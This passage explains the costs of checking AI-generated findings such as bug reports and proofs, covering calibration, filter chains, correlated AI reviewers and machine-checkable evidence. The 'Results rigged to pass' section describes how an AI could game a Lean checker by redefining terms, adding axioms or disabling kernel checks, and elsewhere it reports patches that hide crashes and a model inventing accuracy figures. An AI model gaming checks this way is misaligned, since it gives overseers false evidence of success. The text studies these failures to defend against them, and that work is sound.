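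The band between dismissing and acting on a finding also determines when a quick automatic check is enough. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies a weak check that scores every AI answer from 0 to 1, and a strong check that is reliable but resource-intensive. It proves that, if the scores are accurate probabilities, an optimal policy is to reject answers that score below one threshold, accept those that score above a second, and send the rest to the strong check. These thresholds are the limits for a perfect check, c / C_FN and 1 − c / C_FP, in different notation.

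To save work, a check's scores must be accurate probabilities and must also be sharp, meaning that many of them are close to 0 or 1. A weak check that gives every answer the same score, equal to the overall share of correct answers, is right on average but can't tell good answers from bad ones.

Real scores may not be accurate probabilities, so Kiyani and colleagues also designed an algorithm that adjusts both thresholds as it runs. The user sets targets for the share of wrong answers the algorithm accepts without a strong check and the share of correct answers it rejects without one. The algorithm also sends a small random share of the confidently scored answers to the strong check, because otherwise it could not detect that it was accepting wrong answers. Kiyani and colleagues prove that both error rates stay close to or below their targets over a long enough run, whatever the quality of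 the weak check.

They tested the algorithm on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time, a DeepSeek model scored each move, and the strong check compared the move with the solution.

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both error targets at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Both error targets at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
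| Both error targets at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Weak check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With targets of 5%, the algorithm used 61% fewer strong checks, and the share of puzzles it solved was only about two percentage points lower. The savings were smaller on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of mathematics questions. The algorithm reached 60% accuracy on these problems with 2 strong checks per problem, while strongly checking every answer gave 63.5% accuracy with 2.8 checks per problem. The weak scores also separated correct answers from wrong ones less clearly on these problems. Correct answers averaged 0.64 and wrong ones 0.26, compared with 0.90 and 0.33 on easy problems.

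The strong check in both tests relied on an answer key, so the results leave out the mistakes a human checker would make. The guarantee also limits only the false-positive rate, not the false-alarm share, so when true findings are rare, most of the findings accepted without a strong check could still be false. This problem mattered less in the mathematics test, where between 48% and 92% of the model's answers were correct.

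### Calibrating an AI's stated confidence

All these rules depend on the actual probability that a finding is true. An AI's stated confidence can stand in for that probability only if the AI is calibrated, which means that about 90% of the findings it gives 90% confidence are true, and likewise at other levels. Suppose an AI gives 95% confidence to a group of findings of which only 60% are true. In the example with $100 checks, a team that relied on that figure would act without checking, at an average cost of $400 per finding. If the AI gives 0.1% confidence to findings that are true 2% of the time, the cost is even higher, because dismissing them costs $1,000 each on average.

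DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, studied AI models that could either act on their own prediction or pass the case to a person. They prove that the expected loss rises with the size of a constant bias in a model's estimate of its own accuracy. They then gave eight models tasks such as predicting loan approvals and hotel cancellations, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it passed cases to a person. The models' average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and situation.

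Correcting a model's average bias would not solve this, so a team would need to measure calibration separately for each type of finding. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on toxic comments.

Telling a model the relative costs helps it choose a better threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini how accurate predictions were in each situation, and it made the best choice between acting and handing off the case 65% of the time. This rose to 87% when they also stated the relative costs and let it reason for longer. They then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write out the cost calculation, and its choices became almost perfect. But when they stopped supplying the accuracy figures, it made some up and its score fell to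 about 84%, so those figures still have to be measured.

A common way to estimate the probability that a finding is true is to check a sample of findings at each level of stated confidence and use the share that proves true. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) applies this approach to support requests that an AI can send straight to a department. Sending a request to the wrong department costs five times as much as having a person sort it, so the AI should decide alone only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. The study applies this threshold only to scores fitted to observed results by isotonic regression, a statistical method, and not to the model's raw stated confidence.

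*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measures how much poor calibration adds to costs when a wrong automatic decision costs ten times as much as a human review. Reviewing every item costs 1 per item. At the theoretical threshold of 90%, the cost per item was 0.25 with a calibrated model and 0.99 with a poorly calibrated one, which saved almost nothing. Recalibrating the second model reduced its cost to 0.79.

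A threshold that meets an error target on one sample can miss it on the next. In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026), researchers chose the lowest threshold that kept errors among accepted decisions below 10% on their calibration data. The error rate was 9.2% on those data but 14.0% on new cases. Requiring the upper end of the error rate's 95% confidence interval to be below 10% would have raised the threshold and reduced the error rate on new cases to 10.1%, but the model would have decided 53% of those cases on its own instead of 67%.

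Calibration also fails when the base rate changes. Elkan derives a correction that, in odds form, multiplies the AI's odds by the new prior odds and divides by the old ones. Suppose an AI is calibrated on a benchmark where half the functions contain a bug, and it gives a finding 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1. In a program where 1% of functions contain a bug, the corrected odds are 9 to 99, a probability of 8.3%. The correction assumes that buggy functions look the same in the program as in the benchmark, and that bug-free functions do too.

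Extreme thresholds are the hardest to calibrate because they depend on rare events. If missing a true finding costs $50,000 and checking a finding costs $100, a team should dismiss only findings with less than a 0.2% chance of being true. By the rule of three, the team would have to check about 1,500 findings from a group and find none true to show that the group is below that limit. Those checks would cost $150,000. They can save money only if the group contains more than 1,500 findings, because otherwise the team would check all of them.

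## Filtering findings before a person sees them

A simple rule or a second AI can read a list of findings first and discard those that look wrong. Suppose this filter keeps a share s of the true findings and a share f of the false ones, and a person then spends t hours checking each finding that remains. Without the filter, confirming one true finding takes t / h hours on average, where h is the hit rate. With the filter:

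hours per confirmed finding = t × (hs + (1 − h)f) / (hs)

The bracket is the share of the list that the person still has to check, and hs is the share that is both true and kept. If h is 5%, each check takes an hour, s is 90% and f is 10%, the time per confirmed finding falls from 20 hours to about 3.1. For every 100 findings the AI reports, the person checks 14 instead of 100 and confirms 4.5 on average instead of 5.

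Hours per confirmed finding are a poor measure of a filter, because they hardly reflect what it throws away. A filter that lost three in ten true findings instead of one in ten would still bring the time down to 3.7 hours. The loss shows up only in the discarded pile. In the example, the 86 discarded findings contain half a true finding on average, or one in every 172. Checking all 86 at $100 an hour would cost $8,600, so discarding them pays only if half a true finding is worth less than that. Filtering therefore loses money once a true finding is worth more than $17,200. In general, it pays if:

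V < wt × (1 − hs − (1 − h)f) / (h(1 − s))

This is the break-even rule applied to the findings the filter discards. The filter is worth using if a bug is worth $5,000 to find, but not if it is worth $50,000. The rule assumes the team has enough staff to check everything. A team with time for only 14 checks per 100 findings would confirm 4.5 true findings with the filter and 0.7 without it, so it should use the filter whatever a true finding is worth.

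The findings that pass the filter aren't enough to estimate s, the share of real findings that the filter keeps. A team can estimate s by running the filter on findings that people have already confirmed, but this takes many confirmed findings. If the filter keeps 45 of 50, the 95% interval for s runs from 79% to 96%, and the value at which filtering is no longer worthwhile could be anywhere from about $8,000 to $40,000.

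The formula also assumes that t stays the same. If the filter mostly removes errors that a person would have spotted quickly, the false findings that remain will take longer to reject. In the example, if each remaining false finding took three hours to reject instead of one, the total checking time per confirmed true finding would be 7.3 hours instead of 3.1.

### The order and number of filters

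When several filters run one after another, each has to examine only what the previous ones passed. Suppose a filter costs c per finding and passes a share p of them. Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026), in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models*, prove that the chain is cheapest when the filters run in increasing order of:

c / (1 − p)

A chain of filters costs least when the filters run in increasing order of cost per rejected finding, assuming each filter's pass rate doesn't depend on the order. If two neighbouring filters, A and B, cost c_A and c_B per finding and pass fractions p_A and p_B of what they check, running A first costs c_A + p_A c_B per finding, and running B first costs c_B + p_B c_A. The first sum is smaller exactly when A has the lower cost per rejection. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order therefore lowers the total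 cost, and repeated swaps eventually sort the whole chain.

Running the cheapest filter first can cost more overall. Suppose a rule costs 10 cents per finding and rejects 10% of findings, while an AI reviewer costs 50 cents and rejects 80%. The rule then costs $1 per rejection, and the AI reviewer costs 63 cents. Running the AI reviewer first costs an average of 52 cents per finding, compared with 55 cents if the rule runs first.

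Database programmers use the same ranking to decide which search condition to test first. *Ordering Selection Operators Using the Minmax Regret Rule* (2015) points out that the ranking gives the best order only if the costs and pass rates are known exactly. Both papers also assume that the filters' results are independent. If two filters reject mostly the same findings, whichever runs second will reject few of those that reach it, so its cost per rejection will be much higher than a test on the full list suggests.

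The order of the filters affects what the chain costs but not which findings pass, provided each filter's result for a finding doesn't depend on the filter's position. Adding a filter removes more findings, but the benefit shrinks quickly. Suppose the 14 findings left in the first example go through a second filter with the same error rates as the first and independent errors. It removes another 9 findings, of which 0.45 are true on average. That is one true finding lost for every 20 checks saved, compared with one for every 172 with the first filter. At $100 a check, the second filter loses money once a true finding is worth more than $2,000, so a team looking for $5,000 bugs should use only one such filter.

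### Elastic's triage agent

The search-software company Elastic runs a chain of this kind on its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* says the programme received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, and that a senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report. HackerOne, the platform that hosts the programme, first screens the reports with its own AI. Anthropic's Claude then analyses each remaining report in eight stages, and a second Claude agent assesses the report before seeing the first agent's analysis. If the report looks promising, the system may try to reproduce the flaw on a disposable virtual machine.

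The analysis costs $0.50 to $1.15 per report and rejects about 70% of reports. Trying to reproduce the flaw costs $0.80 to $4.90 and fails to confirm it about half the time. At the midpoints of those ranges, each rejection costs about $1.20 by analysis and $5.70 by reproduction, so Elastic is right to run the analysis first. The two steps together cost roughly $2 for a typical report, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer paid $100 an hour to check it.

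However, Elastic does not let its agents discard reports, and a person makes the final decision on each one. The saving comes from a shorter t, because the engineer starts from a finished analysis and can decide in minutes. HackerOne's initial screening can still reject valid reports, and Elastic does not say how many.

On 764 old reports with known outcomes, the system agreed with Elastic's engineers 85% of the time. Overall accuracy figures like this one don't give s or f. The test may also overstate the system's accuracy, because Elastic tuned its rules on its entire history of more than 3,300 reports, which presumably includes the 764. Elastic says that performance on new reports is what matters.

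Elastic began tuning the system on a sample of 300 reports. It compared the system's decisions with the engineers', added rules to prevent the errors it found, and ran the test again. Five rounds of this raised the hit rate among accepted reports from 52% to 68%, and overall accuracy from 75% to 84%. Testing on the full history then revealed problems that had not appeared in the sample. For example, the system rejected too many reports of cross-site scripting, where an attacker's code runs in another user's browser. The most effective change was to give the system the past acceptance rate for each type of flaw, in effect its base rate.

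### How many true findings real filters lose

Elastic's figures can't show how many true findings its agents would lose if they decided alone. Three studies of other filters can show how many true findings those filters lost, because people had established which findings were real.

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* tested filters on 433 alarms from the technology company Tencent, 105 of which were real bugs. The alarms came from a static analyser, a program that looks for faults in code without running it. The best method combined a language model with information about the paths that execution can take through the code. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms, depending on the model, but kept only 75% to 88% of the real bugs. Filtering cost at most 12 cents an alarm, whereas a person needs 10 to 20 minutes to check one. With GPT-4o, the method removed about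 13 more false alarms than with Claude Opus 4, but also about 13 more real bugs.

Dismissing a warning is harder than confirming one. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* that one run of the program that triggers the error is enough to confirm a bug, but dismissing the warning means ruling out every such run. An AI filter and human reviewers both overlooked a bug in one Android driver. The code checks that a number is no larger than 16 before using it to fill a table with 16 places, which makes a warning about the table look like a false alarm. But certain large negative values pass the check and become 17 when the program shortens the number from 64 bits to 32.

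Li, Zhou and colleagues compared filters on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of them real bugs. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, removed 124 false alarms and 18 real bugs. When they explicitly told it to avoid dismissing real bugs, it removed 123 false alarms and 11 real bugs. Their own filter, which leaves the final decision to a conventional analysis program, removed 102 false alarms and no real bugs, though with only 40 bugs in the test, its true loss rate could still be as high as 7%. Codex was still more accurate, at 73% without the added instruction and 76% with it, against 71% for their filter, because accuracy gives a lost bug the same weight as an unnecessary check.

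The third study, *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), looked for flaws in add-on packages for AI agents. Its detectors flagged 848 cases of possibly exploitable code, of which 315 were real. The researchers tried three filters. A fixed rule that recognises a few harmless coding patterns lost almost no real flaws but removed few false alarms. An AI judge that saw the lines around the suspicious code raised the hit rate from 37% to 60% and kept 90.5% of the real flaws. When it saw the whole function, the hit rate rose to 66.5%, but it kept only 63.5% of the real flaws. On 433 possible leaks of passwords or keys, AI judges reached hit rates of 81% to 89% but missed 5 or 6 of the 22 real leaks. The researchers wanted an exact count of the flaws, so they reviewed every case by hand.

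The last column of the table is the number of findings a filter removed divided by the number of those that were true. Where a study gives only rates, the counts are calculated from the rates and may be off by one or two.

| List and filter | Hit rate before | False findings removed | True findings lost | Checks saved per true finding lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent alarms, GPT-4o | 24% | 322 of 328 | 26 of 105 | 13 |
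| Tencent alarms, Claude Opus 4 | 24% | 309 of 328 | 13 of 105 | 25 |
| Driver warnings, Codex | 20% | 124 of 160 | 18 of 40 | 8 |
| Driver warnings, Codex told to avoid misses | 20% | 123 of 160 | 11 of 40 | 12 |
| Add-on code, fixed rule | 37% | 98 of 533 | 1 of 315 | 99 |
| Add-on code, AI sees nearby lines | 37% | 343 of 533 | 30 of 315 | 12 |
| Add-on code, AI sees whole function | 37% | 432 of 533 | 115 of 315 | 5 |
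| Password and key leaks, AI | 5% | about 408 of 411 | 5 or 6 of 22 | 70 to 80 |

The filter saves money only if a true finding is worth less than the figure in the last column multiplied by the cost of a check. If an engineer paid $100 an hour takes 15 minutes to check a Tencent alarm, the Claude filter loses money once finding the average bug is worth more than about $620. Many bugs in commercial software probably cost more than that, so a team with enough staff would do better to check every alarm.

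The figures are so low mainly because a fifth or more of the findings on these lists were true, so even a small error rate on true findings puts many of them in the discarded pile. On a list with a 5% hit rate, the Claude filter with the same error rates would save about 150 checks for each bug lost. The Tencent study suggests that the company's actual hit rate is below 10%, because the researchers had to leave out many false alarms with incomplete records. At 10%, the filter would save about 70 checks per lost bug, which would save money as long as missing a bug costs less than about $1,700.

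Tencent's reviewers could also check alarms faster instead of discarding some. The study reports that a language model's written explanations cut the time to check an alarm from about 10 minutes to about 3. At that speed, checking all 433 alarms would take 22 hours, compared with 19 hours for checking only the 111 alarms that the Claude filter kept, without explanations. With three more hours of work, the reviewers would see all 105 real bugs instead of 92, although a convincing but wrong explanation might lead them to dismiss some.

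A filter's losses may be concentrated in one type of finding. In *QASecClaw*, Ameen, Alam and Islam (2026) had the model Qwen 3.5 Plus review the results of a Semgrep scan on 2,740 small test programs, some vulnerable and some safe but written to look vulnerable. The filter removed 496 of 560 false findings and lost 40 of 1,273 true ones. Judging by the sensitivity they report for each category, 33 of those 40 were trust boundary violations, where a program mixes trusted and untrusted data. In that category, the filter removed more true findings (33) than false ones (26). In the other categories combined, it removed 470 false findings and lost only 7 true ones. A team could turn the filter off for trust boundary violations, but it should first confirm the pattern on its own code, because the test programs were artificial.

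Ameen and colleagues sent findings to the filtering model in batches of 15 files, and 10 to 15 of the roughly 122 batches failed, mostly because of network problems. Their system keeps every finding in a failed batch, so people have more false findings to check, but it avoids discarding real vulnerabilities because of a failure.

### One verdict for a group of findings

Many scanners combine related findings into one alert. A filter that gives each alert a single verdict must keep or discard all of its findings together, whether true or false. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, studied this with Burp Suite, a program that tests websites by sending them attacks. On two practice websites, Burp Suite reported 91 findings, 70 of them true, in about 30 alerts. The 21 false findings were all in about five alerts, which also contained many true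 ones.

Sun and colleagues tried six language models and several prompts. When a model gave one verdict for all the findings in an alert, no combination removed more than 9 of the 21 false findings, and those that removed 9 also removed at least 25 of the 70 true ones. They then re-sent the web request behind each finding and had a model judge every response separately. With their best prompt, this removed 10 false findings and 16 true ones. In principle, separate verdicts can always do at least as well as a single verdict, because a filter can give every finding in an alert the same verdict.

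The limit depends on how the scanner groups its findings. A second scanner, OWASP ZAP, put 26 of its 27 false findings into groups that each contained 4 to 19 true ones, so a filter that judged whole groups could not have removed any of those 26 without losing true findings. Judging findings separately removed 8 of the 27 false findings but also removed 7 of 55 true ones.

The main test had only 21 false findings, so the difference between removing 9 and removing 10 of them means little. Even the better method was a poor filter. Of the 26 findings it discarded, 16 were true, so it saved fewer than two checks for each true finding lost. Regardless of these results, grouping saves work when one cause, such as a misread function, makes all the findings in a group true or all of them false. Findings grouped by web address don't necessarily share such a cause.

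### Why agreement among AI reviewers adds little

Some filters have several AI reviewers vote, on the theory that a finding is real if it convinces all of them. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes how this failed on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, when more than 80 AI agents, including ten dedicated reviewers, wrongly endorsed a report of a flaw called a padding oracle. A program with this flaw reacts differently to altered messages depending on whether their padding (the filler that brings data to a fixed length) decrypts correctly, and an attacker can use those reactions to work out the contents of an encrypted message.

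The flaw did not exist. The agents had all assumed that the program recovers the real key whenever the padding looks valid. That is true of the original message, but an attacker's altered message yields a wrong key, which fails a later check and produces the same response as invalid padding. Another agent, starting fresh, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two that used a wrong key returned identical values, which refuted the finding.

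A second AI reviewer, like a second human one, adds less evidence when it shares the first one's mistakes. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of true findings and 10% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 9. On a list with a 5% hit rate, its confirmation raises the probability that a finding is true to 32%. Confirmation by a second reviewer with the same rates and independent errors would raise it to 81%. But of the findings the first reviewer confirmed, a similar model might confirm 95% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones. Its likelihood ratio is then 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, and its confirmation raises the probability from 32% to 36%.

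Adding reviewers doesn't remove the mistakes they share. Suppose the reviewers are all models of one kind, and 2% of false findings contain a mistake that every such model makes. All the reviewers will confirm those findings, so the likelihood ratio of a unanimous vote can't exceed 1 / 0.02, or 50, however many reviewers there are. On a list with a 5% hit rate, a unanimously confirmed finding then has at most a 72% chance of being true. If the reviewers' errors were independent, ten reviewers with a ratio of 9 each would have a combined ratio of about 3.5 billion. A single test passed by 90% of true findings and 0.1% of false ones has a ratio of 900, well above the limit of 50 for reviewers with the shared weakness.

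Researchers have measured how strongly the errors of AI judges are related. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if the judges always err together), a common formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1 / ρ and never exceeds it. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the formula to models that judged which of two answers was better. *SynthAVE* (2026) used it for models that checked product data for online shops, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used it for a panel of nine judges. The last column gives the limit for any number of judges with the same correlation.

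| Judges | Average correlation | Effective number | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (five small open models with two prompts each) | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 3 (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 21 (models and prompts for product data) | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

All nine judges on the panel were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. All nine were right on 290 items. Of the 341 items that the judges got either all right or all wrong, they were all wrong on 15%.

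None of these judges reviewed suspected bugs, where the correlations may differ. The effective number describes how much the judges' average error rate would vary by chance, not how accurate they are, so a panel of weak but independent judges can have a high one. On the same 400 pairs of answers, the majority vote of the ten small models was right 60% of the time, counting ties as wrong, and that of the three leading models was right 93% of the time.

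Choosing reviewers from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between three versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation was only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. In *SynthAVE*, however, it was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The second reviewer in Elastic's system is another Claude agent. Hiding the first analysis from it prevents copying, but the agent can still make the same mistake.

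After the failure on OpenSSL, Agarwal required a practical test before reporting any security finding and added a reviewer from a different model family. That reviewer found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that models from the original family had approved. It rejected only about 5 of the roughly 135 findings that the whole process rejected, but all of those had passed the earlier reviews.

Unanimous rejection can be just as misleading. Agarwal's agents all rejected a flaw in lcms2, a library that manages colours in images, because triggering it seemed to require a file of at least 174 megabytes, which no attacker could plausibly deliver. Another agent, told to look for ways to exploit the flaw, found a 4.8-kilobyte file that triggered it, and the flaw became an officially registered vulnerability. The finding survived only because a person overrode the vote. Agarwal did not measure how many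 of the other rejected findings were real.

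## Asking for evidence that a computer can check

Three test cases settled a question about OpenSSL that more than 80 AI agents had got wrong. Where a program can decide in this way whether a finding is true, nobody has to read the false findings, so t0, the time an expert needs to reject one, falls to zero. The break-even hit rate then also falls to zero, apart from the computing cost of the test. If that cost is m per finding:

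net value per finding = h(V − w t1) − m

break-even hit rate = m / (V − w t1)

Suppose a bug is worth $5,000, testing each finding costs $1, and an expert needs an hour, at $100, to confirm a true one. Checking then breaks even if one finding in 4,900 is true. The table shows the cost of getting one true finding if each human check takes an hour.

| Hit rate | A person checks every finding | A program rejects the false ones first |
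|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2,000 | $120 |
| 0.5% | $20,000 | $300 |
| 0.05% | $200,000 | $2,100 |

The last column assumes that no false finding passes the test. If one in 1,000 passed, a list of 10,000 findings with a hit rate of 0.05% would leave a person with 5 true findings and 10 false ones. The test therefore has to be stricter when the hit rate is lower.

### Inputs that trigger the fault

A reproducer is a program or input that makes a reported fault occur. Running it confirms that the fault exists in the version of the software tested.

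The AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA concluded in August 2025, applied this rule on a large scale. Seven teams' systems searched open-source software for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 vulnerabilities, and *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that a discovery scored only if the system submitted an input that triggered the flaw. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the planted vulnerabilities and patched 43. They also found 18 that the organisers had not planted.

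The next table uses data from *SoK*, an analysis of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026). The table leaves out duplicates, and its spending figures cover everything a team's system did, including patching.

| Team | Valid reproducers | Valid patches | Spending | Spending per valid reproducer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 of 43 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 | $2,400 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 of 31 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 | $1,400 |
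| Theori | 34 of 55 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 | $940 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 28 of 35 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 | $2,700 |
| Shellphish | 28 of 31 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 | $2,100 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 of 45 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 | $970 |
| Lacrosse | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 | $7,800 |
| All | 203 of 241 (84%) | 99 of 202 (49%) | $355,500 | $1,750 |

Theori had the lowest hit rate for reproducers, at 62%, but spent the least per valid one. Rejecting its 21 invalid reproducers only required running them. But the contest deducted points for inaccuracy, and Theori would have finished second without that deduction.

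DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a much lower cost of about $152 per success, counting each reproducer, patch, assessment of an alert or correctly linked set of these. At that price, the total spending of $359,000 would have bought about 2,400 successes, but the table has only 302 valid reproducers and patches. The $152 figure probably counts duplicates, since Lacrosse's system alone produced more than 1,200 reproducers for one vulnerability. The seven teams together spent about $5,000 per distinct vulnerability, planted or real, which overstates what a single team would need because the teams often found the same flaws.

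After the final, DARPA offered the teams prizes for finding and fixing flaws in important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000. The average of $10,000 per vulnerability measures what DARPA paid, not what the searches cost.

A test can also make a search usable when most of its alarms are false. In *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution* (Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent described what each of 5,406 functions in 11 web applications should do. CrossHair, a conventional analysis program, then looked for inputs that would violate these descriptions. It reported violations in 39% of the functions, or at least 1,700 of them, and most were false alarms. A second agent judged each alarm, and the system reported a bug only if a test reproduced it on the unmodified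 application. CrossHair's alarms led to 221 reported bugs. The same kind of test reproduced another 829 bugs that the first agent had noticed while writing the descriptions.

### Fixes that make a failing test pass

Some reports include a test that fails on the current code and a fix that makes it pass. This helps a developer locate the cause by showing that the change removes the symptom, but it doesn't show that the fix is correct or even that the original behaviour was wrong. A crash is nearly always a fault, but a test for wrong output depends on someone knowing the right output. One of the wrong findings about curl called correct code faulty and recommended a change that would have introduced a vulnerability. A test based on the same misunderstanding would have failed on the correct code and passed after the change.

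Zhang and colleagues measured how often bad fixes pass automatic checks. They gave two AI agents the contest's planted vulnerabilities, with reproducers. To pass, a patch had to let the software compile, stop the reproducer from working and pass the project's own tests. Experts reviewed the patches that passed and found that 20 of 53 from Claude Code (38%) were wrong, as were 26 of 57 (46%) from a simpler agent. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for example by capping how many times an endless loop could run. Another stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

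Claude Code's patches cost $120 in model fees, and reviewing them took a person-week, or about $4,000 at $100 an hour. Nearly all the cost of a correct patch therefore came from human review that the automatic checks had not eliminated.

These agents are more than a year old, and the better teams in the contest already did well. Theori and Fuzzing Brain submitted 89 of the 103 invalid patches, mostly in bursts on one or two challenges, and 82% of the other teams' patches were valid. The more accurate teams tested each patch against several reproducers, ran the patched program on random inputs or had a language model review the change.

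*SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, reports that OpenAI's Defense Factory, a patching service for its partners, had to roll back only 0.53% of its fixes. That rate doesn't include bad fixes that nobody has noticed. In an earlier study cited in the review, about 7% of 4,080 human security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability completely.

### Formal proofs

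Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a small program, called the kernel, can check every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from Lean's axioms. A proof covers every case the statement describes, whereas a passing test covers only the cases someone tried.

In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs the online database of Erdős problems, chose the conjectures for their interest and difficulty. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none.

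Two successes in 340 attempts is a hit rate of 0.6%, but no mathematician had to read a failed proof. In the earlier Gemini study of Erdős problems, mathematicians had to grade about 200 answers written in ordinary language. Counting failed attempts, GPT-6 Astra's first run cost about $10,000 per solution. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave it more attempts, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more of the conjectures. Computing for all the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solutions. Someone who valued a solution at $20,000 would have gained from the first run but lost money overall.

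### Results rigged to pass

An AI that keeps searching until a program accepts its answer may find a way to pass the check without solving the problem. In Lean, it could redefine a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, add the desired result as an axiom, or switch off the kernel's checks. Adamczewski and Bloom guarded against this with a program called Comparator. It requires the statement and every definition it depends on to match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel in an environment the AI cannot alter. People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolation of that environment.

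Weaker checks need other safeguards. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) asked models for exact formulas for constants known only as decimals. They gave the models at most five digits and used a program to check the answers against up to 20. If a model tried a million unrelated formulas, about ten would match five digits by luck, but the chance that any of those also matched the next 15 is about one in 100 trillion. A model could still calculate the constant numerically and copy the digits into its answer, so an AI reviewer screens the answers for such shortcuts. A formula that passes is well supported but still unproven.

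### What people still have to decide

A correct proof may prove the wrong statement. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in formal mathematics, stress that the kernel cannot establish whether a formal statement captures the intended problem, or whether a result is new or significant. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier AI search of 353 formal statements based on Erdős problems, which resolved nine. These came from seven problems, of which only four were unambiguously solved. Part of problem 741 concerns the "density" of a set, which has several meanings. The AI disproved the statement for one meaning and proved it for another, and it remains open for a third.

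For their benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom took 50 statements from a public library and used AI to help translate the other 18, which Bloom then reviewed. Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a long proof, and it only has to be done once, however many attempts at a proof follow.

Choosing open problems largely ensures that an accepted answer is new, but the ideas behind it may not be. GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture in all six of its attempts, which appeared on first inspection to use three distinct arguments. Bloom has written informal explanations of the five solutions, but mathematicians have not yet fully studied the solutions.

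In security, someone has to decide whether a reproducible fault matters. Granberry and colleagues reproduced 920 of their 1,050 bugs by running the application from end to end. The other 130 have only a test that calls the faulty function directly, so it may be impossible for a user to trigger them. Anthropic has people reproduce most of Claude Mythos Preview's findings before reporting them. Reviewers then reassess the severity, look for an existing fix and write a detailed report. A serious bug then takes two weeks on average to patch.

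The time t1 includes all the human work of confirming a true finding, and a machine check may not reduce it at all. Once t0 is zero, an expert confirms findings at the maximum rate of 1 / t1 per hour. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) similarly predicts that maintainers' time for reviewing and releasing fixes will become the scarce resource as suspected bugs become easier to find.

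### Real problems that no test reproduces

A rule that accepts only reproducible findings discards real problems that are hard to trigger. One planted vulnerability in the contest crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each reproducer 100 times by default, but some teams' systems ran a valid reproducer once, detected no crash and discarded it. If a fault appears at random in 5% of runs, a single run misses it 95% of the time, while 100 runs all miss it 0.6% of the time. Repeating a test is usually worthwhile because each run takes little computer time.

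Sometimes nobody has yet written an input that triggers a bug. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) had AI agents try to write Rust programs that would trigger known bugs in LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. The paper notes that a bug exists whether or not anyone finds such a program, so the choice of AI model could change how many of the 124 candidates entered the study, but not how many bugs LLVM has.

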